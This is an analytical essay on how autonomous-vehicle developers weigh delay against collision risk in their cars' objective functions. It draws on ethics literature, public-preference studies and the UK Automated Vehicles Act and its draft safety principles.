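It matters that engineers could choose other weights, because nobody is to blame for what they can't change. Physics limits how quickly a car can stop on a wet road, but it doesn't determine how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015) similarly argues that vehicle design doesn't always have a single right answer and that engineers shouldn't presume to know it.

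This doesn't make any particular weight wrong, and passing the van may well be the right decision. But the developers owe the people affected a reason for their choice, and a cyclist doesn't have to accept good training results as a reason.

Himmelreich (2018) stresses in *Never Mind the Trolley* that how one reasonable person drives makes little difference overall, but the effects of a fleet's behaviour add up. If passing a stopped van carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision, a driver who passes one a day will have a collision about once in 274 years. A fleet of 10,000 cars doing the same will have about 37 collisions a year and, at 20 seconds a pass, save some 20,000 hours of waiting. If one collision in 200 kills somebody, the fleet will kill a person about every five and a half years. Whoever set the weight accepted those deaths in exchange for the time saved, even if nobody at the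 company did the calculation.

Leaving an aim out of the formula is a moral choice too. Himmelreich notes that how hard cars brake and accelerate affects emissions, wear and traffic noise. A formula with no term for noise gives residents' sleep a value of zero, although a comfort term that discourages hard acceleration may happen to help them. Animals are another example. Berk (2024) reported in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* Waymo's view that braking or swerving for some small animals can itself be dangerous. The bioethicist Peter Singer told Berk he worried that programmers would favour humans and their pets over other animals.

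### Everyday driving or crash dilemmas?

Much of the public discussion of the ethics of self-driving cars focuses on rare crashes. It draws on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a common version for cars, a person suddenly appears in front of a tunnel, and the car must either hit them or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger.

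Himmelreich argues that crosswalks with poor visibility and left turns across traffic also raise important moral questions, which people easily overlook. Human drivers judge by intuition how much to slow down near a crosswalk, but software needs something more exact. The right speed depends on how likely someone is to step out and whether the driver behind expects the car to brake. Training a car to copy human drivers doesn't avoid the problem, because the car could learn their biases. Himmelreich cites research that found drivers discriminate by age, race and income in how they yield to pedestrians.

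Himmelreich also doubts that cars will face many true dilemmas, because the car would need enough control to choose whom to hit but not enough to avoid a crash. At low speed it may have that choice, but a passenger would probably survive hitting a wall, while a pedestrian who was hit might die, so the harms aren't equal. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car may have too little control to choose. He presents this only as a possible inconsistency. He doesn't dismiss dilemmas for being rare, since rare events will happen with enough driving, and the software will respond to them in some way.

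Preparing a car for dilemmas can also make its everyday driving worse. Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine two programmers who disagree about training data. One wants to train the car only on ordinary driving. The other wants to add many examples of unavoidable crashes, so that the car does the right thing in them. The first replies that this could make the car less safe in ordinary driving and might even cause more crashes.

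In a made-up example, a fleet faces two dilemmas over a certain distance, each with five people on one side and one on the other. If the developers train it only on ordinary driving, it hits the five both times and kills 10 people, and 40 more die in other crashes. If they add dilemmas to the training data, the fleet hits one person each time and kills 2, but its ordinary driving gets worse and 50 people die in other crashes. Total deaths rise from 50 to 52, so a programmer who wants to save as many lives as possible should accept a car that makes the wrong choice in both dilemmas. The extra training would save lives overall only if it caused fewer than eight additional deaths in other crashes. Basl and Behrends argue that designers have to choose for the whole range of situations a car will meet, because the choices aren't independent, but they don't recommend either kind of training.

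Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends dilemmas as a way of finding out what matters morally. Physicists use the ideal gas law, although no real gas is ideal, because it shows how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other. An unrealistic dilemma can likewise isolate one moral consideration. In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the automated car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians, but if it accelerates into the motorcyclist, only the motorcyclist will die. A car that simply minimised deaths would ram the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake instead, which suggests that causing a death is morally different from failing to prevent one.

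Dilemmas can show which features of an outcome should affect its value, though they don't help with the probabilities. Critics object that real cars deal with risks, while the outcomes in a dilemma are certain. Keeling replies that a car choosing under risk still needs a value for each possible outcome before it can calculate an expected value.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Keeling accepts that ready-made formulas for crash dilemmas won't work in real cars, which lack information about everyone's chance of survival and often don't follow explicit rules. His argument supports using dilemmas to decide which terms an objective function should have. Dilemmas are much less useful for setting the weights in everyday driving, because a choice between deaths doesn't show how many seconds of delay would justify taking a small risk. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous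 Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, notes that philosophers still disagree about whether the comparison with trolley cases is useful. For setting weights, Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, seems right that many other design choices matter far more.

### Is there a right weight to find?

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that it is often wrong to treat value trade-offs in AI systems as having a correct answer for developers to discover. They distinguish between normative uncertainty, where a system could learn the right standard, and normative indeterminacy, where people have no agreed standard for it to learn. The distinction also applies to how a car trades delay against risk. Recordings of more drivers would show how people pass vans today, but not how cars and cyclists should share the street if the people who use it disagree.

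Dobbe and colleagues take the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, neither option is better than the other, but they aren't equal, because they are valuable in different ways. Suppose a city can't decide between cars that save everyone a minute a day and cars that frighten fewer cyclists. If it still can't decide when the faster cars save one more second a day, the options weren't equal, because any small improvement would have broken a tie. A weighted sum can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher, so developers turn the hard choice into a calculation when they set the weights.

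Such choices may not be indeterminate, since the city may simply need more information. The price that the US government already puts on small risks of death might also help settle them, but somebody had to decide on that price, and it doesn't cover a cyclist's fear.

Dobbe and colleagues argue that hard design choices are political because the people affected differ in their interests and power. They want developers to give those people ways to provide feedback, including dissent that challenges the design's basic assumptions. A company that surveyed only the van's passengers would not get the cyclist's feedback.

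Himmelreich also considers the problem political, because people disagree deeply about values and need a compromise they can live with. In an article for general readers, Himmelreich wrote that these questions concern everyone in a city or society, so they have to agree on answers. Keeling accepts that a solution needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough. This seems right, because even if most residents were happy for cars to pass cyclists closely, that wouldn't make the practice fair to cyclists.

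### Engineers try out an ethics method

In 2016 NHTSA asked companies to voluntarily explain how they had handled conflicts between values. Some manufacturers and engineering organisations objected that engineers had no clear method for handling them, and NHTSA dropped the request a year later. *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (Millar, Paz and colleagues, 2020) presents a method and reports a test of it in a four-hour workshop at Stanford. The 16 participants worked for companies connected with the automated-vehicle industry, and most were engineers.

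The participants all worked on the same problem. A car is 100 feet (30 metres) from a crosswalk where the speed limit is 25 mph, and a pedestrian at the edge has a 20% chance of stepping out. They received California's crosswalk law and graphs of stopping distances and injuries.

The car can easily stop, so the problem is an everyday trade-off rather than a dilemma. At 25 mph, braking at about 2 m/s² would stop it just before the crosswalk. If it is allowed to brake at 4 m/s², it can continue for another 1.3 seconds and see what the pedestrian does. Waiting avoids some unnecessary stops, since four out of five such pedestrians won't step out. But it also makes the remaining stops harsher and leaves less room for error, and the graphs don't show which choice is better.

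Groups of three or four people first spent 15 minutes on the problem without the method. After a short introduction, they listed everyone the car's behaviour could affect, picked three to five of them, and wrote down their goals and values. They then looked for conflicts, such as between a pedestrian and a passenger who both want to get where they are going. They could resolve a conflict by fully satisfying both sides (with a footbridge, for example), by agreeing on a compromise, or by giving one side priority. Finally, each group proposed a design.

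Two researchers analysed a recording of the closing discussion. Participants said they could use parts of the method at work, and valued considering more people and talking to colleagues from other fields. They also thought the method led to better-considered designs. Before learning the method, some groups had already thought of the pedestrian and the car's occupants, but their lists grew much longer afterwards. One participant said people generally have to suppress their values and go along with "whoever [is] the top person".

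Workshop participants found it harder to say what people valued than to list who was affected. They also had no systematic way to decide whose interests to consider first. This is a serious gap for anyone setting weights, because choosing a few people from a long list leaves out the rest. The workshop had no comparison group, and the researchers who designed the method also evaluated it. The results are decent evidence that engineers can learn within a few hours to identify the moral conflicts in a routine driving problem, but the workshop didn't test whether they then choose better weights.

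### Do the law, the market or "safety first" already decide?

Where the law sets a clear limit, a company can reasonably say that legislators have already made the choice and that engineers shouldn't impose their own morality, because following the law respects a decision that society made in public. But the law often permits several ways of driving, and until regulators choose among them, developers do so when they set the weights. On many roads a car may either wait behind a van or pass it, and it may approach a crosswalk at a range of speeds. When Berk wrote in 2024, no regulation covered whether a company's cars could favour others from the same fleet. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer, told Berk that the company could tune its cars to local driving habits, but that regulators should work out whether they like those habits.

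The law can even reward unfair driving. Himmelreich points out that damages in US law depend on the income that a victim's dependants lose. Suppose passing a van has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, and waiting costs the company 20 cents. If average damages are $1 million in a poor neighbourhood and $3 million in a rich one, the expected damages from passing are 10 cents in the first and 30 cents in the second. A company that minimised its costs would program its cars to pass in the poor neighbourhood and wait in the rich one.

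Customers could decide instead, by choosing cars that drive the way they like. Shalev-Shwartz said that an autonomous sports car might drive more aggressively, while a minivan might put the most emphasis on safety. Competition probably works reasonably well for comfort, because the passenger who pays also feels the jolts, but it gives companies less reason to protect an oncoming cyclist, who isn't their customer. Himmelreich adds that people choose products for many reasons other than safety. He expects that leaving safety to consumers would make the roads less safe than regulating it or requiring manufacturers to share what they learn. Companies do have a financial reason to avoid injuring people outside the car, because they have to pay damages after a crash. But cyclists don't usually get compensation for a fright, and the damages have the income bias just described.

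Putting safety above everything else doesn't remove the choice either. A car that strictly followed this rule would stay parked, so any workable version needs a threshold that someone has to set. Protecting one person can also endanger another. Braking hard for a pedestrian who probably won't step out protects the pedestrian but can endanger the people in the car behind. Shalev-Shwartz told Berk that the trade-off between safety and speed affects "99% of the moral questions around autonomous vehicles".

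### Can too much caution cost lives?

If autonomous cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them leads to more deaths. Zenzic, a British organisation that promotes self-driving vehicles, makes a version of this argument when it warns that obsessing about trolley problems could damage the technology's potential to improve safety.

Delaying the release of safer autonomous cars leads to more deaths, which is a reason to release them early but not a reason to keep weights that the company could improve. Suppose human drivers cause 8 deaths per billion kilometres and autonomous cars cause 4. If autonomous cars replace 10 billion kilometres of human driving a year, they save 40 lives a year. If the company delayed the release by a year to adjust the weights, and this lowered the cars' rate to 3, 40 more people would die that year and 10 fewer would die each year afterwards. It would take four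 years to make up the loss. If the company instead released the cars now and updated the software a year later, it would avoid those 40 deaths and still lower the rate to 3.

Cautious weights could cost lives in another way, if slower trips drive customers away. Suppose the cautious cars cause 3 deaths per billion kilometres, and x billion of the 10 billion kilometres go back to human drivers. The yearly number of deaths is then

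3 × (10 − x) + 8x = 30 + 5x

The more assertive cars cause 40 deaths, so the two settings cause the same number of deaths when x = 2. The cautious setting causes fewer deaths as long as less than a fifth of the distance shifts to human drivers.

These calculations assume that the cars are already safer than the drivers they replace. Waymo's crash figures support this for its own taxis but not for other companies' cars. The calculations also assume that autonomous cars replace human driving instead of adding trips or taking passengers from buses. If only half of the 10 billion kilometres replaces human driving, the assertive cars cause as many deaths as they prevent, 40 of each. The argument about delay also assumes that caution, rather than cost or unfinished technology, is delaying the cars, and that early crashes won't turn the public against them.

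In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan quote a condition from Germany's ethics code that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it promises at least to reduce harm. Meeting this condition wouldn't show that the weights are fair, because total harm can fall while the risk to cyclists rises.

### Who is responsible in a large company?

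Many teams influence how a car passes a van, so an individual engineer can fairly say that the result wasn't her decision. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* (Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione, 2021) lists designers, engineers, salespeople, managers and the general public among those involved, and asks how to divide responsibility among them. One example is a company that uses a technology because it is cheap, even though a more expensive one would substantially improve the car's decisions.

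Small decisions by separate teams can combine into a risk that nobody approved. Suppose one team picks a cheaper sensor, another reduces the clearance from cyclists and a third raises the passing speed. If each change multiplies the risk to cyclists by 1.2, each team has accepted a 20% increase, but the three changes together raise the risk by about 73% (1.2³ ≈ 1.73).

Managers are still responsible if they could have had someone check the combined effect and didn't. Each person's share of responsibility should depend on what they knew and what they could change. A manager who demands quicker trips is more responsible than an engineer who adjusts a weight to meet the target. But an engineer who discovers that a setting endangers cyclists should report it, even if she has no authority to change it. If people defer to "the top person", as the workshop participant described, such concerns may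 never reach anyone who can act on them. A company could reduce this problem by naming someone to approve each major trade-off and record the reasons.

Moral responsibility also differs from legal liability. Liability determines who has to pay compensation or face a penalty, while moral responsibility concerns who should have acted differently and who owes others an explanation. A driver who selects Tesla's Mad Max profile has to pay any speeding fine, but Tesla decided how the profile drives. If a fleet regularly frightens cyclists without hitting any, its developers may owe no damages but still have treated those cyclists badly.

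## Can public preferences set the weights?

A company that has to justify its weights to the oncoming cyclist could say that it asked the public. Researchers have tried several ways of asking, but mostly about deaths, injuries and broken laws. To set the weights for the car behind the delivery van, the company needs to know how many seconds of delay justify a small risk.

### From certain deaths to small risks

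The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, a website where researchers at MIT asked visitors whom a car should kill in an unavoidable crash. *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios* reports that the answers varied considerably between cultures. The visitors were volunteers, and because the deaths were certain, their answers don't show how much weight people give to risk.

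In everyday driving, a car can often make a crash less likely or less serious, but not both. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, ask whether a car should minimise the probability of a crash or balance it against severity. They showed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users, and each participant could move the car left or right. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and the total chance of one was lowest with the car in the middle.

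When the cars on either side each held one person, participants left the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When one of those cars held more people, participants moved the self-driving car away from it, although this made a collision more likely overall. They did the same when they imagined riding in the self-driving car. In a follow-up, 99 of 108 people correctly answered that the middle was safest for the self-driving car's passenger, so most participants probably knew they were accepting extra risk.

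A hypothetical case shows how a preference for saving more lives could change where a car drives. Suppose an empty self-driving car is travelling between two cars, one carrying five people and the other carrying one, and the chance of hitting either car halves with every 10 cm of extra clearance. Expected deaths are lowest when the self-driving car drives about 12 cm from the midpoint, towards the lone occupant. Compared with driving midway between them, this raises the chance of a collision by 34% but lowers expected deaths by 25%. It also makes the lone occupant 2.2 times as likely to die.

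Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, gave a similar task to nearly 11,000 people in eight countries and found that preferences were very similar across countries. The cultural differences found in the Moral Machine experiment may therefore matter less for everyday risks. But moving sideways in this task doesn't delay anyone, so the answers don't show how people value time.

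### Turning answers into weights

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, fitted an objective function to people's choices, which they call an ethical goal function. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus and kept the answers of the 87 who passed checks for attention. The method has four steps:

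1. The researchers choose the attributes that count. Here these were physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the situation, how much of a full life the victim had already lived, the legality of the car's action, and environmental harm. Each had several levels, such as no harm, minor injury, severe injury and death.
2. Software combines the levels into scenarios with two possible actions. Each participant saw 24 of 30 scenarios and chose one action or neither.
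3. Every level gets a weight, and the weights of an action's levels add up to its utility, U.
4. A program adjusts the weights until the model makes the participants' actual choices as probable as possible.

If the "neither" option is left out, the model calculates the probability of choosing A over B from the difference between their utilities, using the same formula that preference learning applies to raters' choices. Suppose action A severely breaks the law but hurts nobody, while B breaks it slightly and causes a minor injury. With the published weights for mild scenarios, A scores 1.09 − 0.99 = 0.10 and B scores −0.03 − 0.58 = −0.61. If the actions are otherwise alike, the model predicts that 67% of people will choose A.

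Gros and colleagues fitted separate weights for scenarios with at most a minor injury and for those with a serious injury or death. Between these two groups, the function always picks the action with the less serious level of physical harm, so it would accept any amount of lawbreaking or environmental damage to avoid a serious injury. The researchers based this strict ranking on a pilot study. The main experiment did not test whether people agree with it, because no participant had to choose between the groups.

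Gros and colleagues dropped delay from their original list of attributes because they kept only the five that people had rated most relevant in earlier experiments, then added environmental harm. The outcomes in the scenarios were also certain. The fitted function therefore can't be used to decide whether saving 20 seconds justifies a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision.

In a choice experiment, researchers could ask people to choose between waiting behind the van for different lengths of time and passing it at different levels of risk. Suppose the fitted model deducted 0.05 points for each second of delay and 1 point for each 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. That much risk would then count the same as 20 seconds of delay, which implies a collision penalty of 2,000,000 seconds, the break-even value in the earlier van example.

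### What 63.8% accuracy means

To test their function, Gros and colleagues divided the answers into five parts and predicted each part using weights fitted to the other four. The function predicted 63.8% of choices correctly on average (range 57.5% to 66.6%), compared with 50% for guessing. They left out the 3.4% of answers in which participants chose neither action.

This is good evidence that the choices followed a pattern and that the attributes help explain it. But a function that copies people's choices also copies their mistakes and prejudices, so its accuracy doesn't measure how often a car using it would do the right thing.

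Disagreement between people limits how accurate any single function can be. If participants split 70 to 30 on every question, a function that always predicted the majority's choice would be right only 70% of the time. Gros and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, and got 0.29. If people chose the two actions about equally often overall, this corresponds to a typical split of 77 to 23. As a rough estimate, the best possible function would reach about 77% accuracy, and theirs is about halfway between guessing and that limit. The rulebook in the Reasonable Crowd test matched the crowd's verdict 79% of the time, but this is an easier task than predicting each person's answer.

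The individual weights are less certain than the overall accuracy. In the original models, 43 pairs of weights were so strongly correlated that the data could hardly separate their effects. Before measuring accuracy, Gros and colleagues dropped or merged some of these weights, reducing the models from 23 and 25 parameters to about 14 each. The 63.8% accuracy therefore applies to the simplified models, not to the full set of published weights, which includes those in the example above.

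### Eighteen experts consider a cyclist

*Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios* reports interviews with 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry. The experts watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The passenger had an important meeting, and the opposite lane was empty, but a double yellow line prohibited crossing into it.

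Several experts said that the car should overtake the cyclist, and only one, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said that it should stay behind. Those who favored overtaking argued that staying behind would hold up traffic and frustrate the people in the car, and that the cyclist might find it stressful to have a car close behind. They generally treated safety as essential, but thought the car could break a traffic rule if this had better results for everyone.

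The 17 experts' answers can't be counted as votes to overtake, because the interviewers asked what would happen next and why, and some experts only made a prediction, often that the human driver would take over and pass. One said that UK law allows overtaking a cyclist riding below 10 mph. The team found participants through its own contacts and their referrals, and didn't recruit anyone to speak for cyclists. Experts can judge better than most people whether a gap is safe, but their training doesn't settle how much danger a cyclist should accept so that a passenger can get to a meeting on time.

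### What British workshops asked for

British law requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (June 2026) explores what people think this means. Its researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate groups for drivers and non-drivers. Participants questioned an expert, discussed crash statistics and judged driving scenarios.

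The share of participants who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable standard for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. Many had found the phrase vague or thought it described an average driver, and they accepted it once the organisers used a chart to explain that it meant better than average. Part of the increase therefore reflects a clearer explanation of the standard.

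Participants described the standard mostly in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, leaving space and being considerate. They wanted different things from the cars. Drivers in Norfolk wanted the cars to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, and not to frustrate others by being too cautious. Non-drivers there wanted the cars to follow the Highway Code very closely. Non-drivers in Stirling wanted them to drive more slowly than people do.

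These wishes conflict whenever caution holds up traffic. The workshops recorded the conflict, but participants weren't asked to quantify it. When they discussed crash scenarios, they rarely excused the driver and usually said a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. This suggests they expected very few crashes, but it doesn't show how much slower they would let the cars drive to achieve that.

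### From "people prefer" to "cars should"

Even a well-measured preference depends on who answers. In the Dutch experiment, 80% of participants were aged 18 to 24, 36% mostly cycled, and only 8% travelled mainly by car. In the British workshops, most drivers thought the majority of UK drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Drivers in a survey would probably accept more of today's driving habits than pedestrians would.

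Preferences also depend on what people know and how researchers ask the question. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. Their average guess was less than half the true number. People who underestimate the danger may also misjudge how much delay is worth accepting to reduce it. But information doesn't always bring people's views closer together. In the Department for Transport workshops, people who already thought driving was safe found the casualty figures low for the amount of traffic, while those who thought it dangerous found them high.

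People may also answer differently as passengers. *Reasons and principles* cites a study in which participants favoured cars that protect their occupants at all costs, whereas the Germans who positioned the car accepted a little more risk to themselves to protect a larger group. Both results could be right, since people may accept a small extra risk but refuse certain death. Participants also lose nothing by being generous in a survey, so a better test would give them money and take some of it away when "their" car crashes.

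A majority can also shift risk onto a minority. Suppose 90 of 100 residents never cycle and want cars to pass cyclists closely because each close pass saves five seconds. The ten who cycle object. A choice model fitted to all 100 residents' answers scores close passing about 2.2 points higher than leaving room, since ln(90/10) ≈ 2.2. The cyclists bear nearly all the added risk, but their answers count no more than anyone else's. Gros and colleagues suggest fitting separate weights to groups that think alike, which would reveal the disagreement, but someone would still have to decide how much each group's weights count.

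Some preferences shouldn't enter an objective function even if most people share them. In the Dutch experiment, the victim's age affected people's choices, although many felt unsure about using it and 12% said it should never count. Germany's ethics code for automated driving also prohibits distinguishing between victims by age. A developer who copied the fitted weights into a car would ignore these objections. Surveys are good evidence of what people will accept and of conflicts that engineers have missed, but a preference about other people's safety needs further justification.

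### Who should set the weights?

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes three roles in a decision about risk: those exposed to it, those who benefit from it and those who decide. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) lists some of his questions, including whether the people exposed benefit, know about the risk and have a say in it, and whether the decision-maker gains from putting others at risk. Each candidate for setting the weights does well on some of these questions and badly on others.

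Passengers feel the jolts and the delay, so they have a strong claim to choose how gently the car accelerates on an empty road. They have a much weaker claim to choose how closely it passes a cyclist, who gains nothing from their quicker trip. Selectable driving profiles such as Tesla's combine both choices in one setting.

Companies know best what their software can do, but they also gain when quicker trips attract customers. techUK, which represents the technology industry, argues that no single measure suits every automated vehicle and driving environment, and favours letting manufacturers define and demonstrate how their vehicles are safe enough. That is a good reason to let companies choose their own planners and internal weights, but it doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear. Nobody in the British workshops wanted companies to set the safety standard or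 "mark their own homework".

Regulators have the best claim to make the final decision because they can bind every company and have to answer to an elected government. But they depend on companies for much of the evidence, and the voters who elect that government may mostly be drivers.

A group of citizens who have time to learn and argue can include people who would be outspent in a market or outvoted in an election. But 84 workshop participants have no mandate to decide for a country, and the organisers' choice of experts and examples can affect what they conclude. In Connected Automated Driving's *How to deliver safe, ethical, equitable road use with automated vehicles* (2023), Nick Reed of Reed Mobility proposes that regulators govern the ethical goal functions and that the affected communities help determine them through inclusive deliberation. Reed also co-wrote the British workshop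 research, so the two sources aren't independent.

His division of labour still seems the most defensible. Citizens could recommend how much delay a car should accept to reduce the risk to a cyclist, and regulators could turn this into limits that apply to every company. Companies would have to show that their cars stay within the limits, and passengers could choose a driving style within them. The organisers would have to reserve places on the citizens' panel for cyclists and other people who bear more than their share of the risk, because random selection could leave them out. If one resident in 50 cycles, more than a third of randomly selected panels of 50 would have no cyclists.

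## What does the law say about the trade-offs and their disclosure?

Regulators could set limits on risk and delay that apply to every company, but few existing rules do this, and most disclosure rules concern other information. A company can reveal four kinds of information about the car behind the delivery van:

| Information | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome data | The fleet had 10 collisions in a million passes | Whether the company accepted this rate or made mistakes |
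| Incident report | One car hit a cyclist while passing | How the car scored waiting |
| Safety case | An argument, with test evidence, that the collision rate is acceptable | How much extra delay would have lowered the rate |
| The objective itself | One collision counts as much as two million seconds of delay | How accurately the car estimates risk |

A company may describe its weights in a safety case, but it can usually make the argument without them.

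### What the British Act settles

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally". The Act defines "safely" as driving to "an acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as driving with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The scheme covers only vehicles that nobody has to monitor, so Tesla's supervised driving profiles fall outside it.

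The Act partly settles how to weigh traffic law against delay. A vehicle commits a traffic infraction when it does anything that would be an offence if a person were driving. After a single infraction, the transport secretary can suspend the vehicle's authorisation, fine the responsible company or order it to prevent similar infractions. But the test for authorisation allows a small risk of infractions, which the Act doesn't quantify. A car designed to weigh breaking traffic law against delay, rather than always obey the law, could therefore pass the test if it broke the law rarely enough.

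The law often doesn't decide whether a car should wait behind a stopped delivery van or pass it. British drivers may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so either choice can be legal.

The Act requires a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer with them than without them. The transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle under the scheme until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

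### Ten draft principles without a price for delay

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published in June, contains the draft statement. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. keep control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
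7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory where they operate

None of the principles mentions delay. Taken literally, the sixth principle's phrase "seeking to minimise risk" would make the car wait whenever passing was even slightly riskier. The overall standard supports passing, because careful and competent drivers do pass stopped vans, but the draft doesn't specify how long such a driver would wait first.

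The principles also have no order of priority. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to them, which makes them considerations to weigh rather than constraints. The industry group techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, asks that assessors apply them flexibly, judging behaviour "proportionately and in context". This would avoid penalising a car for a sensible exception, but it would also leave assessors to decide case by case how much risk is acceptable to avoid a given delay.

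The tenth principle comes closest to regulating a learned objective. It says that comparisons with human drivers, and data derived from them, should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey traffic rules. A car trained on such drivers would copy fewer illegal habits. However, the wording concerns evidence that a vehicle is safe and doesn't clearly cover the recordings used to train it.

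### When is an increase in risk disproportionate?

The sixth principle also asks companies to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This addresses cases like the earlier example, in which a city's serious injuries fell from 100 to 60 a year but serious injuries among cyclists rose from 30 to 40.

The draft doesn't say what an increase has to be proportionate to. Ten more injured cyclists might be acceptable when weighed against 50 fewer injuries among everyone else. But the Department for Transport also says in the consultation paper that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. By that standard, the increase is unacceptable however many other people benefit.

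The wording covers only increases in risk. If injuries among cyclists stayed at 30 while everyone else's fell from 70 to 20, no group would face more risk, even if slightly different weights could have helped cyclists too. The principle's heading refers to better safety "for all", which may require more.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, reports that 85% of the 59 respondents who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. Some opponents said that the planned UN regulation already covered fairness, or that fairness had nothing to do with road safety. Organisations, none of them a disability group, sent 65 of the 80 responses, so the respondents weren't a sample of the public.

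Many respondents pointed out that enforcing the principle would require casualty figures for each group. Enforcement could also take years. If 30 cyclists are injured in a normal year, chance alone would produce 40 or more injuries about one year in 20. Separate tests of how well a car detects each group could give an earlier warning. Respondents worried that cars might fail to recognise wheelchair users, children or people who aren't white.

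Lawyers have objected that the draft is too weak. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, Clinch and Chamberlayne describe their law firm's proposal that vehicles should have to take active steps to minimise risk, instead of only "seeking" to. They also think the seventh principle's requirement to be "considerate" around vulnerable people is weaker than the careful and competent standard. Stronger wording would make a violation easier to establish, but it wouldn't specify how much delay a company should accept.

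### Why the draft describes behaviour instead of setting targets

Some people suggested a numerical safety standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but the Department for Transport rejected this for now. It expects too few automated vehicles on British roads in the next few years to produce statistically reliable results. Collision rates also vary between types of road, and police data are unreliable in some areas. Even reliable figures would arrive too late, because the transport secretary has to decide on a vehicle before it has driven much.

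A rough calculation supports the point about data. Suppose human drivers cause 8 deaths per billion km, as in an earlier example. A company with no fatal crashes would need about 375 million km of driving to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. A fleet of 100 cars, each covering 50,000 km a year, would take 75 years to drive that far.

These are good reasons not to make a casualty target a condition of authorisation, but they don't rule out numerical limits on behaviour. The Highway Code already advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and testers could check a similar limit on a track or in simulation before a car carried any passengers. They could also measure how long a car waits behind a van at different levels of oncoming traffic.

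The Department assumes that if each vehicle drives carefully and competently, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers and the roads will become safer. This is plausible, but a car can drive considerately in a test and still misjudge rare situations, so casualty data will have to confirm the assumption later.

The Act would also have allowed a standard above that of careful and competent drivers. The Department chose the minimum because nobody has defined a higher standard, and because exceeding international requirements could delay vehicles that the Department expects to make roads safer. Critics replied that matching good human drivers is unambitious for machines that don't get tired. Participants in the public workshops described earlier gave the standard only moderate support.

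### Explainability is left to other rules

The Department also decided against a separate principle on explainability, which is people's ability to find out why a vehicle behaved as it did. It considers both explainability and cyber security better dealt with elsewhere. The consultation paper cites another document for the government's approach to cyber security, but none for explainability.

Of the 61 respondents to this question in the call for evidence, 61% agreed with leaving out principles on explainability, cyber resilience and the ability to drive without human monitoring, and 26% disagreed. The question covered all three together, so the figures don't show how many respondents wanted each one. According to the Department for Transport, supporters of explainability argued that people need to understand a car's behaviour to trust it, and that without explanations it would be harder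 to oversee ethical decisions or check for unfairness. Respondents had also named transparent, risk-based decision-making as a quality that automated vehicles in particular should have. The Department turned two of the other qualities they named into principles, but not this one.

The government could still require explainability in other rules, although the statement leaves it out. techUK has asked for a public guide showing where the wider framework addresses each major concern, so that people don't mistake an omission from the statement for a lack of protection. Until the government publishes those other rules, nobody can tell whether a company will have to explain its trade-offs or only reconstruct individual incidents.

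### What British regulators could find out

The UK Parliament gave the transport secretary strong powers to obtain information from the company responsible for a vehicle. The secretary can issue an information notice demanding documents for several purposes, including checking whether the vehicle is still safe enough and investigating "whether, how or why" it broke a traffic law. If a car illegally crossed a centre line, officials could ask whether its objective function gave too little weight to the law.

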